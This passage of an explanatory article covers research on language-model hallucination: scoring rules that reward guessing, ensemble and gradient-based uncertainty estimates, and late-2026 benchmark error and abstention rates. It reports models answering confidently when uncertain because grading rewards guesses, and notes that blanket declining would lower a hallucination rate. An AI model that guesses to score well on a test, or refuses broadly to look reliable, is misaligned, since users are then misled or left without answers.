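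The bound also does not make hallucinations inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise answers "I don't know". It makes no false statements, but it is a poor model of its training text. Developers train base models further, in a stage called post-training, which can move them towards such behaviour but make them somewhat less well calibrated.

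### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because of how people grade language models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under this rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores on average

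0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so abstaining is better. At a chance of 75% the average is exactly 0, and at 90% it is 0.6. Grading by accuracy alone would have given the 60% guess +0.6.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much the choice of score matters, using two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The scores in the last column include the 3-point penalty.

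| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −56 |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If it had abstained at random on half of the questions, it would have got only about 12% right. The newer model abstained on about half and still got 22% right, so it was probably declining mainly questions it would have got wrong. Differences in knowledge between the two models may explain part of the gap. Both scores are negative because neither model was told to answer only when more than 75% confident.

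A better scoring rule gives developers a reason to train models to abstain, but a model still needs to tell a 60% chance of being right from a 90% one. Kadavath and colleagues' results show that such estimates can be badly off on subjects missing from the training. A model trained under the new rule on trivia and law might learn when to abstain on those subjects and still guess too often about chemistry. OpenAI argues that good calibration takes much less computation than high accuracy, and gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so. That case is easier than an ordinary English question about an obscure person, because the model can recognise the language as unknown.

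### What several language models reveal together

Samples from one language model all come from the same weights, while separately trained models have different weights. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, November 2026) measured how much of the epistemic uncertainty an ensemble of such models can detect.

They start from the average loss in predicting the next token. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is not fully predictable. For a calibrated model, they treat the rest of the loss as epistemic uncertainty, because it comes from failing to use information in the preceding text. By this definition, Young's ensembles that all learned to predict 50% had no epistemic uncertainty left, because nothing in their input could have improved the prediction.

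Pooling the members' predictions then divides the epistemic part in two:

average loss of members − minimum loss = (average loss of members − pooled loss) + (pooled loss − minimum loss)

The visible part of the epistemic uncertainty is the amount by which pooling lowers the loss, which is zero if all the members agree. The rest is invisible and includes the errors that the members share. Suppose the members' average loss is 0.50, the pool's loss is 0.46 and the minimum possible loss is 0.30. The epistemic uncertainty is then 0.20, of which 0.04, or a fifth, is visible.

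Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared 72 sets of public models and 35 sets of their own small models, which predict one character at a time. Both parts shrank as models grew, approximately as a power of the number of weights. The table uses the powers they fitted for five families to show the effect of making a model ten times larger.

| Model family | Fall in visible part | Fall in invisible part |
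|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 30% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 37% | 53% |
| Character models | 17% | 32% |

Disagreement thus shrinks as models grow, but it accounts for a larger share of the remaining uncertainty. If that share starts at 20%, a tenfold increase in size would raise it to 23% with the exponents for DataDecide on C4, and to 26% with those for Qwen. These modest gains depend on an estimate of the minimum loss, which nobody can observe directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put it between 0.26 and 0.33 nats per byte of text, and acknowledge that the rise can be small for some values in that range. As a check, they estimated the error in individual contexts by comparison with stronger models of up to 72 billion weights, and the share again grew overall.

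The ensembles also disagreed more on specialised material, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. A warning about unfamiliar text should behave this way. However, the study measures next-token prediction, and many tokens have nothing to do with facts. It doesn't test whether the ensembles disagree more about a false birthday than a true one.

Full ensembles are expensive because each member needs its own pretraining. A cheaper method trains one model part of the way, makes copies and continues each copy with the data in a different order. In the character models, this lost much of the disagreement:

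share lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Copies of a model that shared the first half of their training disagreed about 63% less than copies trained separately from the start, and copies that shared 90% of it disagreed about 82% less. LoRA, a common way to adapt a finished model by training only small added matrices, reduced the disagreement by a further factor of two to four. An ensemble made by adapting one base model several times therefore misses most of the disagreement that separate pretraining would reveal.

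### One model and its gradients

Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, published in March, tried to estimate epistemic uncertainty from one finished model. Like Denker and LeCun in 1990, they combine the sensitivity of the output to each weight with the uncertainty of that weight. Calculating the uncertainty of the weights requires training data, which developers of language models rarely release, so they assume that all weights are equally uncertain and independent. The estimate is then

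g_1² + g_2² + …

where g_i is the sensitivity of the answer's average token probability to weight i. It was 46 to 107 times faster to compute than the methods they compared it with, which draw several answers.

The assumption of equal uncertainty discards the record of what the training data covered. In the two-weight model, w1·x1 + w2·x2, the sensitivities are x1 and x2, so the estimate is 25 for both (5, 0) and (0, 5), although the training example determines the answer only for (5, 0). Grünefeld and colleagues reply that estimates based on substitute data can be worse, because they depend on the choice of data. They also argue that equal uncertainty becomes a better approximation in very large networks, where the data constrain only a few directions. In small classification problems, their estimates mostly ranked inputs much as exact sampling did.

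They then tested four language models on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The AUROC here measures how well each method ranks right answers above wrong ones.

| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric estimate, from the token probabilities | 0.60 | 0.60 |
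| Epistemic estimate, from the gradients | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both estimates combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On trivia, the epistemic estimate was barely better than guessing. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for detecting hallucinations than previously assumed, because a model can have as little of it about a false claim as about a true one. But a poor estimate, like the one in the two-weight model, would produce the same result, so the result is weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty itself. Asking the model worked best on trivia but poorly on misconceptions, where a model that has learned a popular error is likely to confirm it.

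### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining is not penalised. When the benchmark appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 40, and attributed its lead over the previous best model mainly to higher accuracy. Among models with public weights, accuracy rises strongly with size.

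The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) used it in September to compare Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for Fable 5.2 on a newer set of questions. The shares of wrong and declined answers in the table are calculated from the published figures.

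| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5 but abstained less, and the two effects cancelled out in the net score. The Decoder reports a similar change in another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5. Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than its predecessor's, but it answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

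Fable 5.2 gave about half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1, even though the newer test leaves out questions that had become too easy. It declined about as many questions as before, so it made fewer errors mainly because it knew more. Its self-assessment may also have improved, since it declined a larger share of the questions it could not answer correctly, but it still gave wrong answers to more than half of them.

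Hallucination rates depend heavily on the denominator. Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to 12% of all questions, but to about 57% of those it did not answer correctly. Developers' own figures may use another definition. Fortune (2026) reported that on launch day OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give the best estimate of performance. These figures are comparable with the rates in the table only if the questions and the definition are the same.

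Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate on the current AA-Omniscience test, at 4%. A much smaller model, LFM3-1.7B, is next at 8%, so a model evidently doesn't need broad knowledge to avoid wrong answers. But a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate can come from general caution as well as from good self-assessment. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many of the declined questions the model would have answered correctly.
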